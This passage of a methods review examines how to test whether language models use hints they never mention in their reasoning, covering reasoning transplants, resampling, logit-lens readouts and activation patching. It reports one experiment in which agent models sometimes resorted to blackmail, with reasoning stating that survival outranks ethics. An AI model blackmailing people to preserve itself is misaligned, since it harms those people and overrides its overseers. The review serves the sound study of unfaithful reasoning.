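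A simpler test supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with three dots and checked whether its answer changed. On 471 questions in one set, Llama 3.3 70B had switched to the metadata hint's option without mentioning the hint. It kept that option on 470 of them without its reasoning, so the written text was evidently not needed for the hint to affect its answers. With the black squares, however, Qwen3 32B dropped the hinted answer on 47 of 65 questions.

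The positive indirect effects have a weakness, however, if the analysis covers only answers that switched, as its description suggests. Reasoning that ends in option A will usually make A more probable wherever an experimenter inserts it, even if the model arrived at A by chance. A suitable control would be reasoning that the model wrote without a hint and that happened to end in A. Only an indirect effect larger than this control's would show that the hint affected the text beyond making it end in A.

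The same calculation could be more informative when the hint doesn't change the answer. If the model answers B with and without a hint for A, its reasoning hasn't been selected for ending in A. A higher probability of A after the transplanted reasoning would then be evidence that the hint affected the reasoning without changing the answer.

### Resampling from the middle of the reasoning

Inserting a whole reasoning text shows that the text carries an effect, but not where in the text the effect arises. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore transplanted the reasoning in stages. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, with exam questions and a hint that a professor favours a wrong option. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers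 choosing that option by more than 10 percentage points.

For each question, Macar and colleagues picked one reasoning text that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after the first sentence, put that sentence into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually and seldom jumped at any one sentence. They conclude that the hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step.

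This procedure improves on the one-step transplant because the model can still correct itself. If a sentence written under the hint were plainly absurd, the model would often backtrack once the hint was gone. But the same selection problem remains, since any text that ends in A tends to lead towards A as more of it is included. The researchers also counted the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, across all their runs rather than only the selected texts. It appeared 30% less often with the hint. This is better evidence that the hint changed the model's reasoning, though not that this change produced the hinted answers.

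Resampling can also test whether a model's stated reason affected the outcome. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues studied a scenario in which four models, acting as agents, sometimes resorted to blackmail. The models' reasoning contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed such a sentence, let the model continue, and repeated this until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed the distribution of outcomes. Sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect.

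A hint experiment could also test whether mentioning the hint affects the model's answer. If the model writes in its reasoning that the professor favours A and then chooses A, the experimenter can remove that remark and any later restatements, then see whether the model still chooses A. The hint itself would have to stay in the prompt, so an unchanged answer would show only that the remark was unnecessary.

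Macar and colleagues also found that sentences written by hand or taken from other models affected the outcome much less than replacements the model itself had produced at that point. This is a reason for caution with tests that overwrite reasoning with foreign text, such as the three dots, because the model may react to the break in the text as well as to the loss of the original content.

### Reading the internal state

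The network's internal state provides evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The logit lens, a layer-by-layer readout, converts an intermediate layer's output into token scores as if it came from the last layer. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to reasoning that contained no hint words. At some positions, hint words such as "Stanford" or "professor" were among the five highest-scoring tokens in an intermediate layer. They often appeared near the word "answer", after contrast words such as "however", and at the start of numbered steps.

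The model therefore still encoded the hint while writing text that never mentioned it. Like a probe, the readout cannot show that this information affected the output, so Zaman and Srivastava combined the readout with mediation analysis.

Attention weights have the same limitation. *H²R* (2026), a study of hints in mathematical training, reports that the share of attention on the original problem fell from 0.65 to 0.25 as the hints became more informative. It calls this mechanistic evidence that the model integrates the hints rather than ignoring them. But attention shares add up to 1, so additional hint text can reduce the problem's share whether or not the model uses the hints.

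Testing whether a model uses a hint requires changing its internal state and watching the output. One way is to block later positions from reading the hint's tokens. If the output probabilities move back towards their baseline values, the model was using information that travelled by this route. If they don't move, the information may have taken another route. For example, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler tokens improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication of four-digit numbers. The benefit did not disappear when the last stretch of filler was blocked from reading anything before it.

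Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. For example, a model reads the same question with and without a hint that the answer is A, and the experimenter copies the state at one position from the run with the hint into the run without it. If A becomes more probable, the copied state contained something that can affect the output. Minder and colleagues used activation patching to find a switch between using the context and using stored knowledge.

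Patching needs its own controls. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies the final token's state from a prompt that spells out a constraint into two other prompts, one in which the constraint applies and one from which it has been removed. The researchers decided beforehand that the patch would count as a success only if it shifted the log-probability gap between the right answer and a tempting shortcut by more than 1.0 in the first prompt and by no more than 1.0 in the second. The limit on the second prompt excludes a patch that pushes every prompt towards the same answer.

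A successful patch also doesn't show that the model normally depends on the patched part. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) therefore uses patching to identify attention heads that can shift the output, then sets those heads to zero and compares the damage with that from zeroing randomly chosen heads.

### Tracing one suggestion through two models

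In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to a user's suggestion. Each prompt contained a person's account of an ethical conflict and asked whether the author was in the wrong. In the test condition, this line came before the question: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

The suggestion lowered accuracy, measured against the verdicts of an online community, from 76.2% to 72.6% in Gemma 4 E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. It was the same for every story, so it was a true hint for some and a false hint for others, and larger changes in both directions may have partly cancelled out. In 500 randomly chosen responses per model to prompts with the suggestion, a keyword search with manual checks found at least 4 acknowledgements of it for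 Gemma and 113 for DeepSeek. The sample included responses whether or not the answer had changed.

Reasoning texts differ from run to run, which makes it hard to compare internal states. Im and colleagues solved this by placing the same written response after the prompt with the suggestion and after the prompt without it. They recorded the model's next-token probabilities at every position in both cases and measured the gap between the two sets using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

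To find where the suggestion affected the model, the researchers trained a small network that edits the model's internal state near its middle, so that the output under one prompt resembles the output under the other. The most important edits were often at the words of the question, which follows the suggestion, and at tokens with little content, such as indentation, line breaks and punctuation.

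They also trained a version to reproduce the internal states instead of the output probabilities. This version matched the states better but the behaviour worse. In DeepSeek, it closed 20.4% of the gap in the output, compared with 47.8% for the first version, and in Gemma it could widen the gap. Much of the difference between the internal states with and without the suggestion therefore had little effect on the output, which is a practical reason not to infer from a successful probe that the model uses the suggestion.

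The researchers tested the original models, without the additional network, by copying the internal state at the question and the low-content tokens from one condition into the other. This closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. The low-content tokens alone accounted for 11.4% in Gemma, and the question alone accounted for 11.3% in DeepSeek. Copying the chosen positions closed about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the gap as copying the same number of random positions.

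None of the patched positions belonged to the suggestion, so information from it must have reached the question and later tokens, and from there affected what the model was likely to write. In the terms used here, the models encoded and used the suggestion, although they seldom mentioned it. Because the response stays fixed, the method can also detect an effect when the final answer is the same with and without the suggestion.

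More than 80% of the gap remained after patching, so most of the suggestion's influence passed through other positions or layers. The gap also includes every small change in wording, so a recovery of 16.2% doesn't mean that 16.2% of the changed answers returned to baseline. In one printed example, patching made "guilt" more likely and "suspicious" less likely as a description of the author's feelings. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one setting and one intervention, and both models are small.

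The control prompt also had nothing in place of the suggestion, so part of the gap may come from the presence of an extra sentence, regardless of its content. Random positions control for where the researchers patched, but not for the content of the sentence. A third prompt with a neutral remark, such as "I have read this twice and am curious what you think", would have helped to separate the effect of the suggestion's content from the effect of adding any sentence.

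With that addition, the method would suit cases in which a false hint leaves the answer unchanged. The experimenter would select questions that the model answers the same way with the hint as with the neutral remark, then copy the internal state from the hint condition into the neutral one. If the hinted option became more probable, the hint's content had an effect that was not visible in the final answer. If nothing changed, the test would rule out an effect only at the patched positions and layers. A true hint patched in the same way would serve as the positive control, provided the model's baseline answer was wrong or had a probability low enough to rise.
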